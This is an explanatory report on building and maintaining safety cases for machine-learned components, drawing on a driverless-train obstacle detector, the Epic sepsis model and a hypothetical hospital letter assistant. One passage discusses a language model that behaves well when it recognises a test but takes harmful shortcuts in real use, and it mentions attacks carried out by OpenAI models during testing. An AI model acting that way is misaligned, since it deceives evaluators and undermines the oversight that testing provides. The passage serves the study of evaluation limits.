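One view is that a case should rely more on policies and the organisation that keeps them as models become more capable. Tests become harder to trust when a model can recognise them, and Anthropic's risk report lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that a model's abilities change suddenly as it gets larger. If test results become a weaker guide to how a model will behave in use, more of the argument has to rest on containment, monitoring, and the people who answer the alerts. Feakins and colleagues' argument for evidence about development also supports this view.

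The opposing view is that such evidence is a weak proxy for measured behaviour. A careless organisation can list as many policies, committees and vetoes as a careful one. British railway companies held accepted safety cases for their whole operations while drivers repeatedly passed the same red signal at Ladbroke Grove. On this view, the hospital learns more from counting the serious errors in approved letters than from all its training records.

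For the hospital, the second view is right. It can count errors easily and often, and no policy should outweigh a high error count. A laboratory worried about a rare catastrophe can't wait for catastrophes to happen so that it can count them, and a clever model may pass its tests for the wrong reasons. The laboratory therefore has to rely more on the organisation, which makes it more important to measure what the organisation actually does. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* similarly treats the contribution of pilots, controllers and mechanics to safety as a measurable part of the system.

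A laboratory could send its staff 60 realistic false alerts at unannounced times over several months. If they investigated 57 properly within the time limit, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate would be about 86 to 99 per cent. This would be direct evidence of how staff behave, but only for the kinds of alert the laboratory tried. OpenAI says its central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A case would also need evidence of how long people take to give that order, including at night and in the week before a launch.

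## Why does the argument weaken when a component is learned from data?

An AI laboratory relies on its organisation partly because nobody can check its models the way railway engineers check signalling software. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from a written specification. Most learned components are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. A training program adjusts the parameters until the network's answers match a set of examples well enough. Engineers do not choose the parameters individually and cannot read them to predict what the network will do with a new image.

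### Three checks that break

Standards for safety-critical software require engineers to trace requirements to code, measure how much their tests cover, and review the design. Thomas and Conrad, following earlier work by Dmitriev and colleagues, explain why each check fails wholly or partly for a neural network.

In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement such as "brake when the train exceeds the permitted speed" to the lines of code that implement it. They can also check which requirement a given line serves, which exposes functions that nobody asked for. They can't do this with a neural network that detects people on the track, because no particular lines of code implement the detection. Part of the network's specification exists only in its training images, so if none of them shows a person in a wheelchair, the specification has an undocumented gap.

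Testers measure coverage by checking whether every requirement has a test and whether the tests have run every part of the code. A part that no test has run may hide an unwanted function. But a neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so testing it on a single random image can run nearly all of its code. A tester could then report almost complete code coverage while having learned very little about the network. Thomas and Conrad found no generally accepted replacement for this measure.

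A learned component is harder to review than ordinary code. An experienced programmer reading code can spot a reversed comparison, but no one can spot a similar error by reading a table of parameters. Tests can catch some of the errors that a review would otherwise catch.

The safety case therefore relies much more on tests. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* (Röhrig, 2025), a report for the German assessment company TÜV Rheinland, points out that engineers cannot prevent the new kinds of fault by careful design or find them by analysis. They can find them only by experiment, and no set of experiments covers every situation. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, does not recommend AI at any of the four safety integrity levels. A company that uses it anyway must justify the exception for its own application, and will also not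 meet many of the standard's requirements for activities and documents.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at York, led by Hawkins, published a method for arguing about such components in 2021. Its full name is Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, or AMLAS. It follows the making of a model through six stages, each with its own tasks, documents and a GSN template for the argument. For an invented detector of people on railway tracks, the stages would be:

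1. Scoping: the writers take a requirement for the whole train, such as stopping before it hits anyone, and work out what the detector must contribute. They describe the line, the cameras and what the train does after a detection.
2. Requirements: they turn that contribution into properties that someone can measure on the model. Some concern performance, such as finding 99 in 100 people within a stated distance. Others concern robustness, such as doing so in rain and low sun.
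3. Data: they specify what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They then collect separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for the final verification.
4. Training: the developers choose a type of model, train it and record the reasons for their choices. If their own tests go badly, they may have to return to the data.
5. Verification: independent testers try the finished model on data that the developers have never had.
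6. Deployment: engineers install the model in the train, test it there and check that the assumptions made during scoping still hold.

AMLAS restores some of the missing traceability. A reader can trace a hazard to a requirement for the model, then to a set of images and a test result. They can't trace it into the model itself, so they can see that the detector passed the tests with rain but not which parameters deal with rain.

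The hardest claim to support is that the data are complete. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) discuss a case study in which Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for cars. The detector had a very restricted operational design domain, but the argument was still huge, and Zeller and Schnitzer found it unclear whether it was complete and detailed enough. They also describe AMLAS as generic because, unlike their own project, it does not start from the particular weaknesses of AI.

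### The 22 concerns of safe.trAIn

The publicly funded safe.trAIn project ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led a group of 16 companies, research bodies, assessors and standards organisations, which tried to build a safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. The detector had to find people on the track and obstacles heavy enough to endanger passengers, such as trees and cars.

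Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report by Siemens Mobility, explain how the project set its target. A regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so the project did not measure failures per hour. It used the probability of failure on demand, meaning the share of dangerous obstacles that the detector misses:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − detected / (detected + missed)

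Safety experts used event trees, which set out the possible consequences of a failure, to derive a limit of 1 per cent. Meller and colleagues equate this with safety integrity level 2, one of the levels at which the software standard does not recommend AI.

The project then listed 22 AI safety concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer use this term for root problems specific to AI that could make a system less safe. The table groups the concerns by what the project did about each.

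| What the project did | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Proposed reviews, documents and a defined process | inadequate specification of the operational design domain; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; too little transparency for those affected; untrustworthy data source; poor understanding of the data; poor design choices for the model |
| Proposed measurements on the data | discriminative bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; inappropriate division between training and test data |
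| Proposed tests of the trained model | fitting the training data too closely or too loosely; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Proposed tests or established practices for the complete system | hardware problems; integration problems; problems with data in operation |
| Could not show that it had dealt with the concern | synthetic data; unreliability in rare cases; uncertainty; data drift |
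| Judged the concern irrelevant | concept drift |

Zeller and Schnitzer name methods for 17 concerns but give no thresholds or results. Their paper therefore shows that the project team knew how to look for these problems, but not that the detector was free of them.

### From a concern to a checkable requirement

"Inaccurate labels" is too vague a concern to test. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) shows how the project made the concern specific for one component, a network that marks which parts of a camera image are track. Each training image has a label, which is a mask that marks the track pixels. If one person marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track bed, the network gets contradictory examples.

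The researchers split the concern into three goals: a sound labelling process, a measured effect of wrong labels, and automatic detection of bad ones. From these they derived requirements with yes-or-no answers:

- The labelling process follows quality guidelines.
- The people who label images pass a test on the guidelines.
- A human inspector reviews more than *x* per cent of the labels.
- Two copies of the network, one trained on accurate labels and one on deliberately damaged labels, differ in performance by no more than a set limit.
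- A person corrects every image that an error-finding program flags, or the team removes it.

They measured performance by overlap, which is the area that both the network and the correct label mark as track, divided by the area that either marks. If the correct track covers 10,000 pixels and the network marks 9,500 of them and nothing else, it scores 0.95. Distant track takes up very few pixels, so the missing 500 could be the far end of the line, where an obstacle would first appear.

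This makes the limits hard to set. Schnitzer and colleagues leave *x* and the other values for a team of safety, AI and railway experts to decide. They warn that fixed limits for a single component can create false confidence, because the component's effect on the train's safety may be unclear. They also accept that dealing with every concern would not give an estimate of the probability of harm.

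The concerns also depend on one another. To test robustness, the researchers listed conditions such as sensor noise, bad weather, dust on the lens and partly hidden objects. They had too few real images of these conditions, so they proposed altering ordinary ones, for example by changing the brightness. The test therefore depends on whether the artificial images are good enough, and the project could not show that they were. The researchers also excluded deliberate attacks from the robustness tests because the risk analysis rated the likelihood of an attack as negligible. The tender office could not make that argument, because bidders who want to win a contract have a reason to attack its system.

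### What the project could not show

A network may perform differently on synthetic images than on real ones. Schnitzer and colleagues proposed checking that the network's average scores on the two kinds of image are close, and that the patterns of activity inside it are also close. The second check matters because a network can have similar average scores on both kinds of image but reach the same answer for different reasons. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that has sufficiently shown that this problem is absent, and their own project did not manage it either.

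For rare cases, the project would have needed a way to find difficult situations within the operational design domain and evidence that the detector handles them. It would also have needed a reliable way to flag objects unlike anything in the training data. The prototype in *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) correctly flagged a shopping trolley as unfamiliar. It can also flag familiar things when important features are hidden, such as a person in an unusual pose.

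Uncertainty describes how far the detector's outputs can be trusted, and it can come from the surroundings, noisy images or gaps in training. If the detector's uncertainty were measured, the train could slow down when it was high. Zeller describes a partial implementation, but Zeller and Schnitzer state that the project did not try to show that it had controlled uncertainty.

Data drift is a gradual change in what the cameras record, such as new vegetation beside the line. Methods for detecting it exist, but the project had not applied them to this train. The project dismissed concept drift, a change in what counts as the right answer, arguing that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. This argument is convincing for people, but less so for the vehicles and other objects that may end up on a track over 30 years.

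### Was it ready for use?

Both assessors who reported answered no. Röhrig writes that detection in the first tests was not yet good enough for the intended use, and that the safety case was not yet convincing in many respects. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres. Even that range would have been modest, because a train that slows by one metre per second every second can stop within 600 metres only from about 125 km/h or less.

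Röhrig had doubts about the case's choice of limits, the number of tests and whether those tests were representative. The project had also not examined the software tools used in training. In conventional programming, a faulty tool may damage code that somebody wrote and can check. In training, the tools produce the component's behaviour, and TÜV NORD warns that their faults are harder to discover.

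Siemens Mobility gives a more favourable account. Meller and colleagues say the project never aimed for a finished product or a complete proof of safety, and the assessors found its approach plausible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. The accounts are compatible, since Röhrig also calls the basic method promising if carried out more fully and precisely. But an institution deciding whether to use such a detector needs a judgement of the detector as well as the method. The assessors' judgement of it carries weight because they were partners in the project and had no obvious reason to be harsh.

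The project added a part, nicknamed "section 2½", to the technical safety report that EN 50129 requires. It covers uncertainty, especially dangerous faults that testers found but developers could not remove. A programmer can usually correct a wrong line of code, but retraining a network to fix one mistake may cause others, so the case has to list the known faults that remain and explain why the train is still safe. The hospital could usefully keep a similar list, for example of drugs whose names the model is known to confuse.

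According to Meller and colleagues, Siemens Mobility's later AutomatedTrain project deals with moving trains into and out of service and detects obstacles entirely without AI. Global Railway Review quotes a Siemens manager's conclusion that the project "demonstrates that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible". Even if it does, it doesn't show that anyone can yet make the safety case for a learned detector.

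### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of obstacles. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The detector needs 299 tests in a row without a miss to support the project's limit of 1 per cent, and about 300,000 to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. If it misses one obstacle, the 1 per cent claim needs 473 tests instead of 299.

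A good detector can easily fail the stricter version. One that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, ten times better than the target, has a 26 per cent chance of missing at least one in 299. If the developers then retrain it, they have a new model and must restart the test. They also need new test cases, because they may have tuned the model to pass the old ones.

Collecting these tests from real traffic is very slow. If a train meets less than one dangerous obstacle a year, a fleet of 50 trains would need at least six years to meet 299. To support the claim of 1 in 100,000, the fleet would need at least 6,000 years. The project therefore used dummies of people and cars at a railway site in Berlin, along with synthetic images.

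The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 300 in half a minute, but if they all show the same dummy on the same piece of track in the same light, they are closer to one test than to 300.

Representativeness is harder still, because extra tests do not improve it. Suppose 2 per cent of real obstacles are of a kind the tests never include, such as people lying between the rails in snow, and the detector misses all of them. It then misses at least 2 per cent of obstacles overall, twice the limit, even if it has passed a million tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 real obstacles fall outside the tested kinds, the testers would need a random sample of 299 real obstacles, all of tested kinds. The project used artificial tests because real obstacles are rare, and that rarity also makes it hard to check that the tests resemble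 reality.

Research on other railway uses supports the same conclusion. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) surveys 68 studies of learned fault detectors and reports that many approaches do well in controlled experiments but are not robust with real railway data and hardware. Dangerous faults are rare in the data, which makes detecting them less reliable.

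The hospital is in a better position. It produces 2,000 letters a week, so it can draw a random sample of real appointments and have clinicians check the drafts. Its first sample was unrepresentative because it came from only four clinics, and the hospital can correct that within a month.

### What engineers can add around the model

One reply is to divide the operational design domain into very small parts. Instead of "people on the track", the requirements would cover a standing adult on straight, dry track in daylight at 200 to 300 metres, then the same adult in rain, and so on. Engineers can check that each part has training images and tests. Thomas and Conrad think this partly solves the tracing problem and could show that every requirement has a test. They see no comparable way to measure how much of the network the tests have exercised.

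The number of small domains grows quickly as conditions are added. Six conditions with four values each, such as four kinds of weather and four distances, give 4,096 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent in every combination would take about 1.2 million tests in total, without a failure. Engineers can concentrate on the combinations that matter most, but they then need to justify leaving out the rest. A list of domains also can't include a condition that nobody thought of.

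Another reply is to pair the learned component with a simple checker that engineers can verify in the usual way. One example is the program that compares doses in the hospital's drafts with the prescribing record. It checks doses well but does not detect missing warnings. On a train, a laser scanner with conventional software could report any solid object on the track without identifying it. The train might then brake hard for a plastic bag, and Thomas and Conrad include avoiding unjustified emergency braking among their safety goals.

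Engineers can also combine detectors that work in different ways, such as a camera with a neural network and a laser scanner with ordinary software. If each misses 10 per cent of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. But suppose that thick fog accounts for 5 per cent of encounters and defeats both. To miss 10 per cent overall, each must then miss about 5.3 per cent of the remaining obstacles, and the share missed by both is

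0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or 5.3 per cent, more than five times the target. A case that relies on two detectors therefore needs evidence about the conditions that defeat both. Zeller's design for safe.trAIn includes AI and non-AI detectors side by side, but Röhrig reports that the project considered such separate paths without putting them into practice, and that it was unclear whether combining the components improved the result.

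Thomas and Conrad conclude that careful work on a learned component may by itself achieve basic integrity, the grade below the four safety levels, or perhaps a low safety level. Most safety-critical uses need more than that, and the system around the component has to provide it.

### What the car and aviation standards offer

The car industry has written more of this down than the railways have. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes how to build an assurance argument for AI in road vehicles from evidence gathered in four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying the result. But it does not specify which AI safety requirements a system must meet, as Zeller and Schnitzer point out, so each company still has to choose and defend its own.

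In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, for the management processes of a research centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. The certification is evidence about those processes and does not show that any particular car can detect a pedestrian.

Thomas and Conrad report that aviation's equivalent, working number ED-324, was due at the end of 2024 but had not appeared by January 2025. They also describe an alternative to detailed rules, in which the applicant argues for three broad properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, the specification must describe what people need, the product must meet the specification, and anything else the product does must be harmless. Innocuity is especially difficult to show for a neural network, because nobody has a list of the other things it does.

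### Why general-purpose language models are harder

The train detector has one task, and a person can usually say whether it succeeded. The model inside the hospital's assistant can write letters, translate, give legal advice and produce computer code. AMLAS assumes that the writers can specify what the model must do and what its training data must contain. The hospital can at least roughly specify what the model must do for clinic letters, though even trained clinicians may disagree about whether an omission is serious. It can't specify the training data, because the model's developer chose that data for other purposes and may not disclose it.

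People also discover abilities after training has finished. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions for an existing OpenAI model. Its accuracy on one set of problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent, with no change to its parameters. A tester who had not thought of those words would have greatly underestimated the model. A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, like the one in a safety case published by Google DeepMind, therefore needs evidence of how hard the testers tried. Anthropic's risk report also warns that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, tests of a smaller model are a poor guide to a larger one.

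The most serious problem is that a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. The 3/*n* rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This is reasonable for a railway detector, which processes a dummy the same way whether or not engineers are watching. But suppose a language model takes a harmful shortcut in 1 task in 50 in use, and never when a task looks like a test. It could pass 300,000 tests, which would give a calculated bound of 1 failure in 100,000 tasks, while the true rate was 2,000 times higher.

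Developers no longer treat this as a remote possibility. Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's training guidelines, both from 2026, address it. That is evidence that the two companies take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. The attacks that OpenAI's models carried out during tests also showed that tests and real use are hard to keep apart.

An institution can avoid part of the problem by testing on its own work. The safe.trAIn project suggested running a detector silently during normal service, known as shadow mode. The hospital could do the same with real appointments, so that the model would have little to tell it whether it was on trial or in use. This works for errors common enough to appear in a few thousand letters. It is less useful to a laboratory that fears rare and deliberate misbehaviour, because ordinary work offers few occasions for it.

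### What interpretability and formal proof can add

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model gives a particular answer. The safe.trAIn project used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Engineers could measure how much the highlighted area overlapped the track, and so identify a network that was relying on the trees beside the track. Röhrig objects that the value of these maps depends heavily on how a person interprets them.

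The project also measured how strongly different concepts influenced the network's decisions. For the class "obstacle", the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "human on the rails" received identical scores. Zeller takes this to mean that the network was responding to something common to both kinds of picture. This is a useful warning that the network might miss a person in different surroundings. But the method takes a lot of resources, does not work for every model and has no agreed thresholds for a good score.

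Similar methods for language models look for internal patterns that correspond to ideas, and could help show whether a model treats a task as a test. A team that finds a worrying pattern has a defeater. At present, though, all these methods are better at finding a fault than at showing that none exists, because a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

Formal proof can show that a fault is absent if somebody can define the fault mathematically. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved several properties of small neural networks, each with 300 internal units, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The inputs were quantities such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, so it was possible to state exactly what the network should do when that aircraft was far away. For a camera image, engineers can sometimes prove that a slight change in brightness will not alter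 the network's answer. They can't prove that the network finds every person, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a person in terms of pixels, just as nobody has one for "a faithful summary of the appointment".

For the hospital, proof is more useful for the ordinary software around the model. Engineers could prove that the program never sends a letter without a recorded approval, or that the assistant's account can't change a patient's record. Both proofs would hold whatever the model wrote, provided the specification was right and the rest of the computer system worked as assumed, but they wouldn't make the drafts more accurate.

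## How can a case stay valid when the model or its setting changes?

Clinicians at the invented hospital found 3 serious errors in 1,000 drafts. That result describes one version of the model, working from the notes of four clinics, during the weeks of the test. Two years later, the hospital's model, patients and habits may have changed while its assurance case still cites the same result.

### Four kinds of change

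If the supplier alters the model, the claim that fewer than 1 draft in 100 contains a serious error no longer has evidence behind it, because the clinicians tested the earlier version. The supplier might not announce the change, a risk that Lee and colleagues also raise. To check for this, the hospital could rerun the same 200 sets of notes every week and compare the drafts. It might discover that the model had changed, but probably not that it had got worse. If the error rate rose from 3 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000, the expected number of serious errors in 200 drafts would rise only from 0.6 to 2.

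If the people or cases that a model meets change, the old test results are still correct, but they are no longer a guide to today's cases. This happened in 2020 to an AI model that warns hospitals of sepsis, made by Epic Systems, an American supplier of patient record software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure how many alerts were right.

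Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. A weekly count might have given slightly earlier warning. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9 or 10 per cent for two months, and it reached 15 per cent in the third week.

Staff may put the model to new uses. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* uses the term "practice shift" for one form of this, in which clinicians use a tool on patients it was not meant for. All the evidence in the case can be sound and the top claim true, but the claim does not cover the new use. For example, if one clinic starts using the assistant for letters to insurers, the error count for routine letters stays the same, so a manager who watches that figure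 does not notice the change.

Finally, people may act on the model's predictions and so change the outcomes it is judged by. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and early treatment prevents it in 20 of them. The records then show 10 cases among 100 alerts, so the model seems to have been wrong 90 times instead of 70, because the 20 prevented cases look like false alarms. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments confounding medical interventions. A supplier who retrains the model on these records may teach it that similar patients are at low risk.

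The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and a common definition of sepsis treats those orders as signs of a suspected infection, so a false alert can be counted as correct. In both situations the monitoring data are misleading, which makes this kind of change especially hard to notice.

### The Epic sepsis model

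A model's setting can change as soon as a new hospital starts using it. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then checked its scores for 27,697 adults across 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Tossing a coin would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but Singh's team found 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but sepsis occurred in only 12 per cent of those. It identified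 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

The two sets of figures measured different things. Epic used hospitals' billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. In Toulmin's terms, Epic had real data but a weak warrant, because a model can predict when a doctor will act without giving the doctor a useful warning. The study doesn't show that the model got worse over time.

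In a later study of about 77,000 adults at Michigan, the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the researchers counted every score during the stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The figure fell to 62 per cent when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they counted only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The timing matters because a score that rises in response to a doctor's test order gives that doctor no new information.

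Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, while version 1 ran unseen in the background. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they measured against the moment doctors first seemed to suspect sepsis, the new version's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90.

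But the right alert threshold varied greatly between hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set it at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Even with the right threshold, between 74 and 87 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

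Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently for 198,494 visits to a group of Massachusetts hospitals. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They also checked its performance week by week over five and a half months and found no decline. This is useful evidence about the effect of changes in the patients, but clinicians never saw the scores, so the study couldn't detect any change caused by their reactions to them.

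### Attaching a limit to each assumption

In a dynamic assurance case, the owner keeps checking the argument against measurements from the system in use. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, define the aim as justified confidence that the risk stays at the level somebody originally approved. For the hospital, the work has five steps:

1. List the assumptions on which each claim depends, including assumptions about people.
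2. For each assumption, choose an indicator, which consists of a measurement, a limit, and the period or number of events over which to measure.
3. Decide in advance who must do what when the measurement passes the limit, and how quickly.
4. When that happens, take the action, find the cause, and follow the argument upwards to see which claims have lost their support.
5. Change the system, the claim or the limit, and record the reason.

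For the clinic letters, the record might contain these four entries, one for each kind of change:

| Assumption | Indicator | Limit | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier has not changed the model | version number stored with every draft | any change | return to the approved version, or write letters by hand until the new one passes its tests |
| Clinics' notes are like those in the test | weekly share of drafts made from very brief notes | twice the share in the test | suspend the assistant in the affected clinics and check 300 new drafts |
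| Staff use it only for routine adult letters | unapproved uses among 300 random letters a month | one | find out why, then block the use or test it and widen the case |
| Doctors have not come to trust the drafts too much | hard planted errors that doctors catch, out of 100 in ten weeks | fewer than 40 | halve the number of letters per session and test again |

The last limit should rarely cause a false alarm, but it can miss a smaller decline. If doctors still catch half of the hard errors, as the hospital found earlier, they will catch fewer than 40 in 100 by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. If their true catch rate falls to 30 per cent, the hospital will almost certainly notice. If it falls to 40 per cent, the hospital has slightly less than an even chance of noticing. With a higher limit, the hospital would detect more declines but also have more false alarms.

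The result also takes ten weeks. In clinics with brief notes, 2,000 drafts a week would contain about 12 hard errors. If the catch rate fell from 50 to 30 per cent, about 2.4 more faulty letters would go out each week, or about 24 before anyone acted. If the hospital cannot accept that many, it has to plant more errors or find a faster indicator.

### The indicators of UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, published in March 2023, added lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard requires a safety case with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim and compares a measurement with a limit.

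*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind these indicators. A lagging indicator counts events that have already happened, such as crashes. A leading indicator warns of them, for example when a vehicle's emergency functions activate unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

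Accident counts alone can take too long to show that a system has become less safe. In Denney and Pai's example, an aircraft steers itself along a runway using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. It should leave the side of the runway no more than once in a million taxiing operations, but an airport with 1,000 operations a day would need almost three years to reach a million. In the meantime, staff might let aircraft stray further from the centre line to clear the runway faster, and the extra risk could go unnoticed for years if no accident happened. Denney and Pai therefore also count failures of the protective measures, such as occasions when the system should have disengaged the network but did not.

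When a vehicle fleet exceeds a limit, the company can reduce speeds, keep vehicles out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground them all. A larger fleet needs a faster response because it encounters the same hazard more often. UL 4600 also requires the company to consider, before a software update, whether the indicators need to change.

A claim is false if an indicator passes its limit, but it can also be false while every indicator stays within its limit. Ratiu and colleagues list 11 ways in which the approach could fail, including indicators that give warning too late and responses that do not work. They suggest additional indicators to monitor the first set. One detects losses that occur without earlier warning from indicators lower in the argument. Another detects when a new breach occurs before staff have finished analysing the last one. They have not yet validated these additional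 indicators. The hospital could still use the idea. If a family doctor reports a dangerous letter while all four indicators are within their limits, the hospital needs a fifth indicator.

### Updating a train and a frontier model

*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes the safe.trAIn project's plan for updating its obstacle detector. Under the plan, developers retrain the detector after faults in service, changes in the surroundings or new legal requirements. Engineers test the new model by itself, then in simulation, on the train's hardware and in field tests, where it runs first in shadow mode and then in control of the train. An independent assessor must approve the updated safety case before the railway puts the model into service.

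Conventional railway software changes only every few months or years because reassessment takes so long. Zeller and colleagues want to speed up the cycle by automating its stages. Automation can shorten testing, but the assessor still needs time to judge whether the new results support the existing argument.

Researchers have made similar proposals for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Lee and colleagues build on an earlier design for a "dynamic safety-case management system". They propose linking claims to live measurements and keeping each approved version of a case in a registry, so that auditors can trace what changed.

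*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes the time a developer needs to react in its argument. The developer claims that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse below a threshold, and that it would notice a rising risk and reduce it before it reached the threshold. The paper allows one month for this but describes the figure as an arbitrary placeholder. A real case would need evidence for its own figure. If a way to bypass the safeguards could spread online in days, the developer would have to show that anyone using it would still need more than a month to cause serious harm.

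This partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that safety cases for AI neglect the rest of a system's life. It does not help once a developer has published a model's parameters, because the developer cannot change or withdraw the copies that other people hold.

### What the indicators miss

Some harms appear too late to serve as a warning. If a letter leaves out a scan due in two years, the patient may suffer long after the supplier has replaced the model. Other harms are never recorded. Price argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that mistakes by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that problems such as worse performance for certain groups fall outside the usual reporting system. The hospital therefore has to check letters for errors itself instead of waiting for complaints.

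Indicators also measure only what somebody thought to measure. If patients started reading their clinic letters online and misunderstood the abbreviations, none of the hospital's four indicators would change.

Adding more indicators also adds false alarms. If each indicator gives a false alarm one week in 50, the hospital with four indicators will investigate about four false alarms a year. With 100 indicators, it would investigate about two a week, and its managers would soon feel about them as the nurses at Michigan did about sepsis alerts.

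Making the case again from scratch after each update takes a lot of staff time. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on every draft, checking 1,000 drafts takes 167 hours. Doing this every month would take 2,000 hours a year, more than one full-time post. Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, warn that the effort of maintaining cases puts developers off, or leads to badly managed cases that create false confidence. They designed a way to store a GSN case so that software can help manage changes.

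*ACCESS* (2024) proposes that software constantly re-evaluate parts of a case from live data. The software reports whether those parts are still valid but does not control the system, so a person still has to act on the report. It also can't detect when a metric no longer measures what it used to. Suppose the clinicians who audit letters become busy and stop looking for omissions. The recorded error rate falls from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the software marks the claim as valid, and the case appears stronger. So someone has to reread the reasoning periodically, even when every indicator is within its limit.

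### Expiry dates, frozen versions and staged release

An expiry date forces that rereading. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one, because patients, treatments and methods of measurement change. The hospital could state the date in its case and switch the assistant off after 12 months unless the duty holder signs a new version. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes retesting AI devices at intervals that grow longer if the results are stable. The hospital might retest after three months, then six, then twelve. An expiry date can catch slow changes that no indicator covers, but if something goes wrong the week after a renewal, the date won't force another review for almost a year.

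Freezing a model's version prevents only the supplier's changes. Version 1 of the Epic model used fixed coefficients, and its alerts still jumped when COVID-19 arrived. A frozen model also keeps its known faults, and a hospital that stays with it may miss a better version.

The hospital can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. It might use the new version for 5 per cent of its letters (100 a week) and check them all. Under the testing bound for learned components, about three weeks without a serious error would show that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 100. A silent run beforehand would let the hospital check more drafts, but it could not see how doctors react to the drafts until they start using them.

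### Approving changes in advance

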